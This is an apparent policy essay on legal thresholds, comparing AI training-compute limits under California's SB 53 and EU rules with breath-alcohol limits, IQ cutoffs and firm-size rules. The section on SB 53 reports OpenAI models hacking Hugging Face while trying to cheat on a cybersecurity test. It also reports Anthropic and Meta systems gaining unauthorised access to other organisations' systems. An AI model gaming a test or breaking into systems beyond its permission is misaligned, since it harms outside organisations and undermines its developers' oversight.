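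SB 53 and the EU's rules both count the compute used in reinforcement learning, whereas loss doesn't reflect this training. But reinforcement learning has sometimes used very little compute for what it adds. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 chip-hours for the extra training that produced R1, compared with 2.8 million for the model it started from. That extra 5% raised the score on the same mathematics competition from 39% to 80%. A developer just under a compute threshold before such training could easily still be under it afterwards, with a far more capable model.

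Finally, a trained model does better when it uses more computation on each question. OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the competition problems with one attempt each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000. Training compute was the same in all three cases, so a threshold based on it doesn't reflect whether a user can pay for one attempt at a problem or a thousand.

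### What a 10^25 model of 2023 would take today

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of loss had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their plausible range was 5 to 14 months. If that rate continued, then after three years:

**compute needed = 10^25 ÷ 2^(36 ÷ halving time in months)**

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which is a halving every six months.

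| Assumed rate | Improvement over three years | Compute in 2026 that matches 10^25 FLOP in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Halving every 8 months | 23 times | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Halving every 6 months | 64 times | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Halving every 5 months | 147 times | 6.8 × 10^22 |

On the eight-month estimate, a developer could now match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations using less than a twentieth of the compute. At the 2024 prices Jack Clark used, that compute would cost about $440,000 instead of $10 million.

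DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough check on the estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. Epoch AI puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At the estimated rate, matching GPT-4 21 months later would take 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 came out at that point, used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and was somewhat better than the original GPT-4, so progress over that period was at least as fast as the estimate.

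The true figure for 2026 may be lower. Ho and colleagues measured loss, so their estimate leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Progress in pretraining also seems to have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

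Larger training runs can't explain much of that change. Over a short stretch of the scaling curve, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by about the same amount, so compute must double seven times as often for the loss to fall seven times as fast. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and had driven all of the earlier trend, it would now have to grow 4^7-fold, or about 16,000-fold, a year. OpenAI must have improved its methods or its training text. Some of the fall may come from training text that happens to resemble the company's code, in which case other abilities would have improved less.

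Hans Gundlach and colleagues, however, argued in 2025 that many of the known compute savings are large only for large models, and that progress for small models has been much slower than people assumed. If so, a developer with a small budget can't count on the full improvement in the table. The halving times are also averages over many models, so they don't guarantee that a model trained with little compute in 2026 matches a 2023 model at any particular dangerous task.

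### Frontier models below 10^26

The most direct evidence about the American threshold comes from McCandlish, Kaplan's co-author on the scaling laws and a co-founder of Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 he posted on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he added that some had used considerably less, that outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute, and that much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms. A forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), reports that he clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

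McCandlish referred only to "most" models and gave no total for any of them, so we can't tell which were under 10^26 or by how much. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of training runs, commented in the same thread that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement. He thinks the models under 10^26 probably include several versions of Opus 4, which he had earlier estimated at about 3 × 10^26. If so, his earlier estimate was at least three times the actual figure.

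Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient, but McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for a lower threshold, which he expects would affect Anthropic more than most developers. Leading companies normally keep these figures secret for commercial reasons, and a company trying to avoid regulation would be very unlikely to volunteer that most of its models fall outside the main definition in California's law.

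Under SB 53, a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the model, although it publishes long safety reports anyway, and the duty to report critical incidents doesn't apply to the model. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained at least one model above the threshold. The threshold can therefore cover the right company but miss most of the models that company released this year.

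This is stronger evidence against the 10^26 threshold than DeepSeek-V3 was. DeepSeek-V3 showed that a follower could cheaply match a large model a few months later, so regulators still had some warning. McCandlish was talking about models that advanced the frontier themselves, so there was no earlier, larger model above the threshold to alert anyone.

McCandlish still calls compute an important basis of AI research. With a given method, a developer gets a better model by using more of it. But he expects the amount needed for a given ability to fall faster as AI systems take over more of the work of improving algorithms. He wants regulators to also look at what models can do and how much they speed up research.

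A better pretraining method lowers a model's loss even if compute stays the same, so a threshold could use pretraining loss instead of compute. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each company adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but doubts that loss is enough on its own. Pretraining loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, and it can change with the training recipe or the format of the test. oaoage also reports his worry that a cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a regulator could compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves.

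### From ability to harm

The second link is harder to measure because the same ability can protect people or hurt them. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Epoch AI judges that the models with the strongest hacking skills had so far mostly helped defenders find and fix serious flaws. Epoch attributes this largely to OpenAI and Anthropic restricting who could use those skills. If either company had published its model's parameters, the danger would have been much greater with the same training compute and ability.

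Restrictions on the best models also protect the public only for a while. Epoch cites estimates that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about as good at hacking as Claude models released four to seven months earlier. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol jumped sharply above the earlier trend, so Epoch is unsure how long open models will take to reach their level. When one does, the risk may be higher than when that level of ability first appeared, even if the open model took less compute to train.

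Specialised models further weaken the link between training compute and harm. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company reported that their software for designing medicines had generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours, after they set it to favour toxicity instead of penalising it. They made none of the molecules, and a list of molecules is far from being a weapon, but the software was tiny compared with a modern language model.

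President Biden's executive order allowed for this by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion units of training data, comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 by the formula. That is 22 times the order's threshold for biological models but about 2% of the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53, which has no lower one for biology. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, which probably did more for safety than a smaller training run would have.

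Judging a model by its general ability can also overstate the danger, as it did in the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. These cases suggest that compute helps predict how broadly capable a model will be, but is of very little help in predicting which harmful tasks it can do, who will have access to it or what it will try to do.

### Why SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. California's SB 53, which aims in part to prevent autonomous cyberattacks, was in force. Yet the state concluded that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

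Accounts of the reason differ. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, attributes it to the type of harm. Developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also ties the reporting duty to injury or damage. According to 凤凰网's account of his post, McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold.

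The statute has both requirements. A report is due only if the incident involves a frontier model, so the model has to be above 10^26. The incident must also be of one of four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
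- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Evaluations designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

Nobody was killed or injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that the act treats as catastrophic. That rules out the first three kinds, regardless of the models' training compute. The fourth, which requires no injury, is the closest fit. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion shouldn't apply because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI. But the state would still have had to find that the models deceived their developer and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

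The definition of harm was therefore probably enough to exclude the incident from the reporting duty, and a threshold of 10^25 would have made no difference. The compute requirement may also have excluded it, but OpenAI keeps its training totals secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' data. His explanation is more plausible for Anthropic itself. Mission Local reports that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either. Any Claude model below 10^26 that did this would have been outside the reporting duty even if it had injured someone.

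The proposals that followed mostly concern which incidents and stages of development the law covers. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of new models during training and testing for incidents such as break-ins, although one expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could also help OpenAI keep its lead over smaller rivals. In November the Governor of California announced, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a report that recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage from training to release, state baseline standards for all AI companies, and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Under such rules, a developer might have to report a break-in even if it hurt nobody.

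Capability tests did better than either part of SB 53. Epoch AI wrote with hindsight, the day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but it cites earlier results. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulated company network, which it estimated would take human experts several working days. Another evaluator had found that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered new flaws in widely used software. These tests showed that models like OpenAI's could carry out such an attack, but not that they would. A training total would have shown neither, because it doesn't distinguish a model good at hacking from one good at chemistry.

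### Hooker's criticism after two years

Sara Hooker made the fullest case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that smaller, newer models often outperform larger, older ones, and that much of the improvement now comes from techniques applied after pretraining or during use. She also argued that scaling laws predict loss far better than they predict particular abilities.

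Some of her examples are weaker than they look because they compare parameters instead of compute. She notes that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But a small model can easily use more compute than a large one if it is trained on more data. BLOOM was trained on only 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3 8B, which also has 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much. Her comparison of Llama 3 8B with Falcon 180B is stronger, since Falcon used about five times as much compute and still performed worse.

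Newer evidence supports her main argument much more strongly than those examples did. The figures for o1 and GPT-4.5 show how much capability a developer can add after pretraining, and McCandlish's disclosure shows that models can reach the frontier without crossing 10^26. Anyone who expected the 10^26 threshold to cover the most capable models for several years was wrong.

Her complaint that the exact numbers lack a scientific basis is less damaging, because it applies to a sensible alcohol limit too. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agrees that nothing changes in kind at a "talismanic number" but points out that governments use such numbers in every other field to help keep rules narrow and proportionate. It also accepts that compute thresholds can become obsolete as algorithms improve. The difficulty is that the capability represented by a given amount of compute keeps changing. More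 compute still tends to produce a better model if the method stays the same, whereas a higher THC reading may not indicate a worse driver even on the same day.

Defenders such as Heim and Koessler reply that compute, though an imperfect filter, can still be the best one available early on. They are right about the timing, since there is no model to test before training starts. Hooker suggests setting the threshold relative to other current models and combining compute with other signs of risk, but these proposals don't remove the need for some early measure. A relative threshold would follow the frontier better, but a developer would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they keep secret.

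But the reply holds only if an early filter catches most of the models worth examining. A regulator who examined only models above 10^26 this year would have skipped most of the new Claude models, including some of the most capable in the world, so a threshold of 10^26 is no longer a good enough filter. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is ten times lower, which leaves more room for gains in efficiency, and the Commission can also designate models below it. This makes the EU's use of a crude measure more defensible, but McCandlish said that some models used considerably less than 10^26, so it is unclear how much of that room is left.

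## How errors of measurement affect proof near the line

Blood alcohol predicts crash risk much better than training compute predicts how dangerous an AI model is, but a court has only a machine's reading of a driver's alcohol level. That reading can be on one side of 0.08% when the true level is on the other.

### A reading of 0.082%

The largest source of error in a breath test is the breath itself, according to the King County District Court's *Order Suppressing Defendant's Breath-Alcohol Measurements* (Washington State, 2010). The result varies with how much air people blow, how fast and at what temperature. An exercise in Indiana University's *Practice Mathematical and Statistical Problems* lists results for twelve breaths from one person, ranging from 0.083% to 0.090%. The machine's error explains less than a fifth of that variation.

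Suppose a driver gives two breath samples that average 0.082%. A formula in the Washington State Patrol's *Computing Confidence Intervals in Breath Alcohol Analysis* (1999) puts the standard deviation of a single reading at that level, which is the typical size of its random error, at about 0.0051. Averaging two readings divides this by the square root of two, which leaves a standard error of 0.0036. The average is therefore just over half a standard error above the limit:

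**(0.082 − 0.080) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 0.56**

If the errors follow a normal curve, the probability that the true level exceeds 0.08% is about 71%.

| Average of two readings | Probability that the true level exceeds 0.08% |
|---|---|
| 0.081% | 61% |
| 0.082% | 71% |
| 0.084% | 86% |
| 0.086% | 95% |
| 0.089% | 99% |

A civil court usually asks whether something is more likely than not, so a 71% chance that the driver was over the limit is enough. Many American states suspend licences in separate administrative proceedings, which generally use this lower standard. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges avoid putting a number on that standard, but a 29% chance that the driver was under the limit looks like a reasonable doubt. The same reading could therefore be enough to suspend a driver's licence but not to convict her.

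The calculation treats every true level as equally likely before the test, so the probability would be higher if the driver had told the officer about six recent drinks. It also assumes that the machine doesn't consistently read high or low, but Washington allowed a bias of up to 5% in either direction. On a machine that reads 3% too high, a reading of 0.082% corresponds to a true level of 0.0796%. Calibration can't remove all doubt about bias. Hwang, Rogers and colleagues, in *Measurement of uncertainty of the calibration for the Intoxilyzer 8000*, put the uncertainty from calibration alone at ±0.0036 for readings below 0.10%, which is more than the 0.002 at issue here.

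### Margins, repeat tests and redefined offences

One response is to require a safety margin above the limit. According to Indiana University's exercises, the British limit is 0.08%, but prosecutors don't bring a case unless the average blood result is at least 0.086%. The Nebraska Supreme Court took a similar position in *State v. Bjornsen* (1978), holding that a test must show the prohibited level "outside of any error or tolerance inherent in the testing process".

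A margin protects innocent drivers but also lets more guilty ones go free. Under the Washington formula, a driver whose true level is 0.078% has a more than one in four chance of an average reading at or above 0.080%, but only about a 1% chance of reaching the 0.086% required with the margin. A driver at 0.083%, who is over the limit, would escape about four times in five with the margin and one time in five without it. Legislators who dislike that result can lower the limit and keep the margin.

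Repeat tests reduce both kinds of mistake, since the average of four breath readings has half the random error of one reading. They don't reduce bias, because a machine that reads high will do so every time. The King County court found that two readings above the limit can still give a corrected average below it.

Washington's laboratory could calculate the uncertainty of each breath test result but did so only on request. For an average of 0.085%, one calculation gave a 99% range of 0.0733% to 0.0961%. From October 2009 to August 2010, the laboratory made about 650 such calculations, compared with 25,000 to 30,000 breath tests. The district court excluded results that came without a stated uncertainty. In *State of Washington v. King County District Court West Division* (Appelwick, 2013), the appeal court held that the omission did not make every such result inadmissible. Defendants who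 know to ask about the uncertainty can still raise it at trial.

Legislators can also avoid the problem by making the reading itself the offence. Idaho's law prohibits driving with an alcohol level of 0.08% "as shown by" a test. In *Elias-Cruz v. Idaho Department of Transportation* (2012), the state's supreme court held that the machine's margin of error was irrelevant, because the law depends on the test result rather than the driver's actual level.

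This simplifies proof by changing what the state has to prove. It does little harm to road safety, since on the Virginia Beach curve a driver at 0.082% has only about 4% more crash risk than one at 0.080%. But it is unfair to some drivers, because two people with the same blood alcohol level can get different verdicts if one police station's machine reads slightly higher than another's.

### IQ scores and the death penalty

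American courts have examined measurement error most closely in death penalty cases. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with an intellectual disability, and left the states to decide how to identify them. In Alabama, defendants must prove that, more likely than not, they have an IQ of 70 or below and serious difficulty coping with everyday life, and that both began before the age of 18. Doubt about an IQ score therefore tends to hurt the defendant, unlike doubt about a breath test, which hurts the prosecution.

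Florida treated an IQ score of 70 as a strict cutoff. Freddie Lee Hall had seven valid scores between 71 and 80, so the state's courts refused to consider other evidence that he was intellectually disabled. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected this approach because Florida had treated the score as conclusive, when psychologists would also consider how the person lives, and had ignored the test's margin of error. A score of 71 is consistent with a true score anywhere from about 66 to 76. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Court applied the same reasoning to a score of 74, with a range of 69 to 79. Because the range extended below 70, the Texas court had to consider the rest of the evidence.

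Neither decision explained how to combine several scores. Joseph Smith, whom an Alabama court sentenced to death for a 1997 murder, scored 75, 74, 72, 74 and 78 on five tests. The lowest score had an error range of 69 to 75. In his federal case, Alabama's expert tested him and got 74, while Smith's expert got 78. The trial judge called it a close case, looked at Smith's school records and daily life, and found him intellectually disabled. The federal appeals court agreed.

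The U.S. Supreme Court took *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) to decide how courts should weigh the cumulative effect of multiple scores. On 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case in one sentence, without giving reasons. The decision in Smith's favour therefore stands, and the general question remains open, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* notes.

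Alabama now suggested that courts could use the average, the median, the highest score, a composite or the overlap between error ranges. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, supported the dismissal partly because Alabama hadn't asked the lower courts to require any of these methods and none of the experts, including its own, had used one. She also pointed out that specialists disagree about which way to adjust. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent cited studies suggesting that a person's higher scores are more informative, while a professional association argued that when several scores cluster near the boundary, the true score may be lower than all of them. Alito thought the Court had a duty to provide workable rules and had left lower courts "unmoored", The Washington Times (2026) reported.

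Smith doesn't have a strong case on measurement error alone. His scores average 74.6. If each had a standard error of 3 points and the errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of about 1.3 and would be more than three standard errors above 70. The errors may not be independent, since a flawed test can produce the same wrong result repeatedly, as the Court observed in *Hall*. But *Hall*'s other point supports the ruling better: intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number", which would be true even if IQ tests were perfectly accurate. A driver with a reading of 0.082% can't make the same argument, because a per se law prohibits the alcohol level itself.

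### What counts as training compute

Unlike a driver's alcohol level, a model's training total depends partly on which computing the law counts. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider checking its model against the 10^25 threshold should generally include all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. That covers the first large training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and generating synthetic training data, including samples the provider discards.

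The provider can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. If it trains a small model on a larger one's answers, it can leave out the larger model's training. It can also leave out generating publicly available artificial data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" toward its threshold, but it doesn't mention synthetic data. President Biden's executive order was even vaguer, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

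Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for leaving fine-tuning out of the compute count because it usually took little compute compared with the first run, and because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model so often that measuring it again each time is impractical. They noted one exception, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its first run. The case for leaving out later training has weakened because reinforcement learning now accounts for much more of what the best models can do.

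These choices can decide whether a model is over the line. Suppose a company generates artificial data for a model, keeps the best tenth and discards the rest:

| What the company counts | Running total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| First training run | 8.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus generating the data it kept | 9.3 × 10^24 | No |
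| Plus generating the data it discarded | 1.11 × 10^25 | Yes |

The EU guidelines require the last figure. But if all the generated data were public, the total would return to 9.1 × 10^24, even though the model would be the same.

### How large the errors are

A developer can estimate the total from parameters and tokens, or from its chips:

**training compute = chips × seconds of use × top speed × share of top speed achieved**

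The developer has logs for all four, while outsiders usually have to guess at least one. Suppose a company reveals only that it trained a model on 4,000 H100 chips for two to three months. Each chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. The total would be 6.2 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 30% of that speed for 60 days, and 1.5 × 10^25 if they ran at 50% for 90 days, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25. Real estimates can be further off. Vladimir Nesov's earlier figure for Claude Opus 4 was probably at least three times too high.

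Even chip logs can overstate the compute that counts toward a threshold. To save memory, training software often repeats some calculations instead of storing the results. Repeating a full forward pass through the model adds about two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, an increase of about a third. The guidelines exclude this repeated work, but a count of every operation the chips performed would include it.

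The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute if, in the provider's best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company that estimates 9 × 10^24 might therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. It doesn't have to notify the Commission on the basis of that estimate, though it should keep tracking its use of compute. Breath tests are more precise. Two standard errors on either side of a 0.082% reading come to about 9% of the reading.

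A 30% difference in training compute has little effect on what a model can do. By the 2020 scaling law, 30% more compute lowers a model's loss by about 1.3%. As with alcohol, a measurement error of that size matters mainly because so many duties begin together when the threshold is crossed.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

If a model's original developer keeps training it, the guidelines add that compute to the model's total. Many companies build on models that somebody else trained. A company that modifies such a model normally becomes a provider, with its own duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

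Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a second company uses 5 × 10^24 to adapt it. The one-third line is 10^25, so the second company isn't a provider. But developers often keep their totals secret, and if the second company can't know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10^25, so the line drops to about 3.3 × 10^24. The same modification then makes the company a provider with the heavier duties, including notifying the Commission, because it couldn't determine how much compute the original model took.

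The Commission chose a third because it expects a modification that large to change a model significantly, and it acknowledges that few modifications may now meet the test. Smaller modifications can still matter a great deal, as the extra training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 did. That training took about 5% of the original chip-hours, so another company doing the same work would have been far below the line. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a company as a provider, but the company would have little warning.

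SB 53 has no comparable test. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a company that adapts another's frontier model doesn't normally fall under the act.

### Who holds the evidence

In a drink-driving case, the police own the breath-test machine and the state keeps its calibration records. The driver can challenge the result but can't repeat the test the next day. In Smith's case, each side could hire a psychologist to retest him. With training compute, the regulated company owns the chips, keeps the logs and chooses the estimation method.

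An EU provider that crosses the threshold must report its total to two significant figures and describe how it calculated that number. A company whose own estimate is 9.5 × 10^24 doesn't have to send the Commission anything. The Commission can now demand information, but it first has to suspect that the estimate is wrong, and outsiders' figures are usually too rough to show an error. In California, the attorney general would have to prove that a model exceeded 10^26, largely from the developer's own records.

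Washington's laboratory rarely volunteered the uncertainty in its breath tests, and an AI developer has even less reason to volunteer the uncertainty in an estimate that falls just below the threshold and so exempts it from the law. Legislators could require any developer whose estimate is within 30% of the threshold, above or below, to submit its calculation.

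## How people change their behaviour around a threshold

A developer's training total may come out just below a legal threshold by chance or by design. A single case rarely shows which, but many cases together can. Economists use two main methods to study how people respond to legal thresholds.

A bunching study counts the cases at each value and looks for an unusually large number just to one side of the threshold. Suppose a country has 300 firms with 47 employees, 290 with 48, 400 with 49, 150 with 50 and 260 with 51. The trend across the other sizes suggests about 280 firms with 49 employees and 270 with 50. So there are 120 more firms than expected at 49 and 120 fewer at 50. A law that applies from 50 employees would be the obvious explanation.

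A regression discontinuity study compares later outcomes for people just above and just below a threshold. If chance decided who fell on which side, the two groups should be alike except in how the law treated them, and any later difference between them is probably due to that treatment. The method fails where people can choose their side, because those who take care to stay below a threshold may differ in other ways from those who cross it.

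### French firms with 49 employees

Many French employment laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. The firm must then set up and fund a works council (elected staff representatives), form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and follow a more expensive procedure if it dismisses ten or more people at once. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and based their main estimates on manufacturers in 2000.

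In these records, the number of firms falls steadily as size increases, except that it spikes at 49 employees and drops sharply at 50. The shortage of firms extends to about 59 employees, because firms that would otherwise have grown slightly past 50 did better by stopping at 49. About 12% of firms with 49 employees were exactly the same size a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. Firms just below 50 employees were also unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some of them could have grown.

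To estimate what the duties cost, Garicano and his co-authors treated them as a tax on labour and calculated how large a tax would produce the pattern in the records. They arrived at 2.3% of wages, less a fixed amount:

**yearly cost in average annual wages ≈ 0.023 × employees − 0.94**

For a firm with 50 employees, that is about a fifth of one person's annual wage. At 59 employees it is about €14,000, and company accounts suggest that a firm earns roughly that much extra profit by growing from 49 to 59 employees, which explains why the gap ends there. Oddly, the formula subtracts a fixed amount, although setting up committees should add a fixed cost. One proposed explanation is that the records a firm has to keep also help it run more efficiently.

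They put the total loss at 3.4% of French GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The first figure is higher because minimum wages and union agreements limit how far wages can fall, so the extra cost causes unemployment instead. Neither figure subtracts the benefits that workers may get from the laws. The 2.3% estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly a firm's returns diminish as it grows, and the other values they tried gave estimates from 0.7% to 5.9%.

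Firms did more than hire fewer people. *Why small isn't always beautiful*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the research, reports that firms just below the threshold had staff work longer hours, employed more skilled workers and in some cases split into smaller companies.

Some firms may have reported the wrong number of employees. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring fewer employees than they had rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Carelessness wouldn't explain why understating by one person became more common at 50 employees, by two at 51, and so on, each of which gives a declared figure of 49.

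Firms faced no tax penalty for declaring a false size on their tax returns. The declared size was usually the only public information about how large a firm was, so unions and employees relied on it. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared size passed 49. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) found in a longer paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, that works councils and profit-sharing did not follow the recalculated size in this way, although the law was supposed to depend on the real workforce.

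Garicano and his co-authors had also tried payroll data. They found a weaker drop at 50 but a similar cost, which they attribute to their method, because it relies mainly on the lower number of firms at every size above 50 and less on the spike. Askenazy and his co-authors see no clear drop in the payroll data. The dispute isn't settled, but the estimate of 3.4% is probably too high, because a firm that hides its fiftieth employee avoids many of the duties without giving up the employee.

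### Why the size of the jump matters

Tax law shows more clearly how a jump at the threshold affects behaviour. In the earlier income tax example, the rate rose from 10% to 20% only on income above $50,000, which economists call a kink. If the 20% rate applied to the whole income once it passed $50,000, the tax bill would jump from $5,000 to just over $10,000, which they call a notch. Someone above the threshold would then have to earn $56,250 to keep as much as a person earning $50,000, so nobody would have a financial reason to earn an amount in between.

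Pakistan's income tax had notches of this kind. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, found a large, sharp cluster of taxpayers just below the notches and too few just above. Yet most people who would have kept more money after tax with a lower income did not respond. Some may not have understood the rule, and others may have been unable to adjust their income so precisely. Kleven and Waseem also estimate that taxpayers were only modestly sensitive to tax rates in general; the response at the notches was large because crossing one cost so much.

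Kolber argued for smooth law mainly on grounds of fairness. These results also support it on practical grounds, because people have less incentive to arrange their affairs around a particular number when a legislature raises duties gradually.

### Crack cocaine cases at 280 grams

The people who respond to a threshold aren't always the ones it regulates. In 2010 the US Congress raised the amount of crack cocaine that triggers a ten-year minimum sentence from 50 grams to 280. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, compared about 50,000 federal cases from before and after the change. The new number made the comparison easier because weights cluster at round figures such as 50 or 100 grams regardless of the law, but they didn't cluster at 280 before Congress chose it.

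Courts recorded between 280 and 290 grams in 0.5% of cases before the change, and that share rose by 3.3 percentage points afterwards. A dealer who knew the law would have tried to stay below 280 grams, so a cluster of cases just above that weight is the opposite of what we would expect from offenders. Tuttle found no such cluster in records of the drugs that police seized, but did find one in prosecutors' case files.

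Prosecutors can influence the weight because it isn't limited to what the police find. They can add amounts that an informant describes, or hold one person responsible for what a whole group sold. Between 20% and 30% of prosecutors accounted for the cluster of cases around the threshold, and those who moved to another district tended to keep doing this there.

Some prosecutors were probably raising the weight to reach the 280 grams needed for the minimum, since the extra cases seem to have come mostly from the range between 50 and 280 grams. If these defendants had sold much more than 280 grams and prosecutors had simply stopped counting once they had enough for the minimum, cases above 290 grams would have become rarer, but they didn't. Plea bargaining doesn't explain the extra cases either, because the excess was even larger among cases that went to trial.

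The increase was about 3.4 percentage points for Black and Hispanic defendants and 1.4 for white defendants, although the two groups had almost the same distribution of weights between 60 and 280 grams before 2010. Crossing the line added about two years to a sentence, so this difference adds to any unfairness in basing minimums on weight.

The practice became less common when the weight became harder to prove. Before June 2013, a judge could find that a defendant had reached 280 grams if it was more likely than not. The *Alleyne* decision that month required proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the prosecutors' files, the share of cases between 280 and 290 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016. These shares are higher than the courts' because many of the files record no weight. Attorney General Holder's policy of leaving quantities out of some charges began two months after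 the decision, but more than two-thirds of the defendants in the 280–290 gram range had criminal records too long to benefit from it.

### Drivers just above 0.08%

Drivers have a strong reason to stay below the alcohol limit but can hardly aim for 0.079%. In *Punishment and Deterrence*, Hansen (2015) examined 512,964 breath tests from Washington State and found no cluster of results just below 0.08%. Drivers just above and just below the limit were also alike in age, sex, race and previous tests. Which side they fell on was apparently due to chance, including random error in the breath-test machine, as a regression discontinuity study requires.

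The main estimate uses 95,111 tests from 1999 to 2007, with readings between 0.03% and 0.13%. Hansen counted a driver as a repeat offender if the police tested them again within four years, or if they refused another test. About 10.3% of drivers just under the limit were repeat offenders by this measure, and being just over the limit lowered the rate by about 2 percentage points. Hansen gives the relative fall as 17%, although 2 points out of 10.3 is slightly more. Washington increases penalties again at 0.15%, and crossing that threshold lowered repeat offending by about another percentage point.

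Hansen's comparison is evidence about penalties because they increased at 0.08% without a similar change in danger. Average fines rose by 32% and average time in jail by 44%, and a first offender's licence was subject to a 90-day suspension. Hansen describes the conduct of drivers just above and just below the line as "in essence identically risky", and the comparison depends on this. If drivers at 0.081% had been much more reckless than those at 0.079%, a later difference between them could have reflected that recklessness instead of their punishment.

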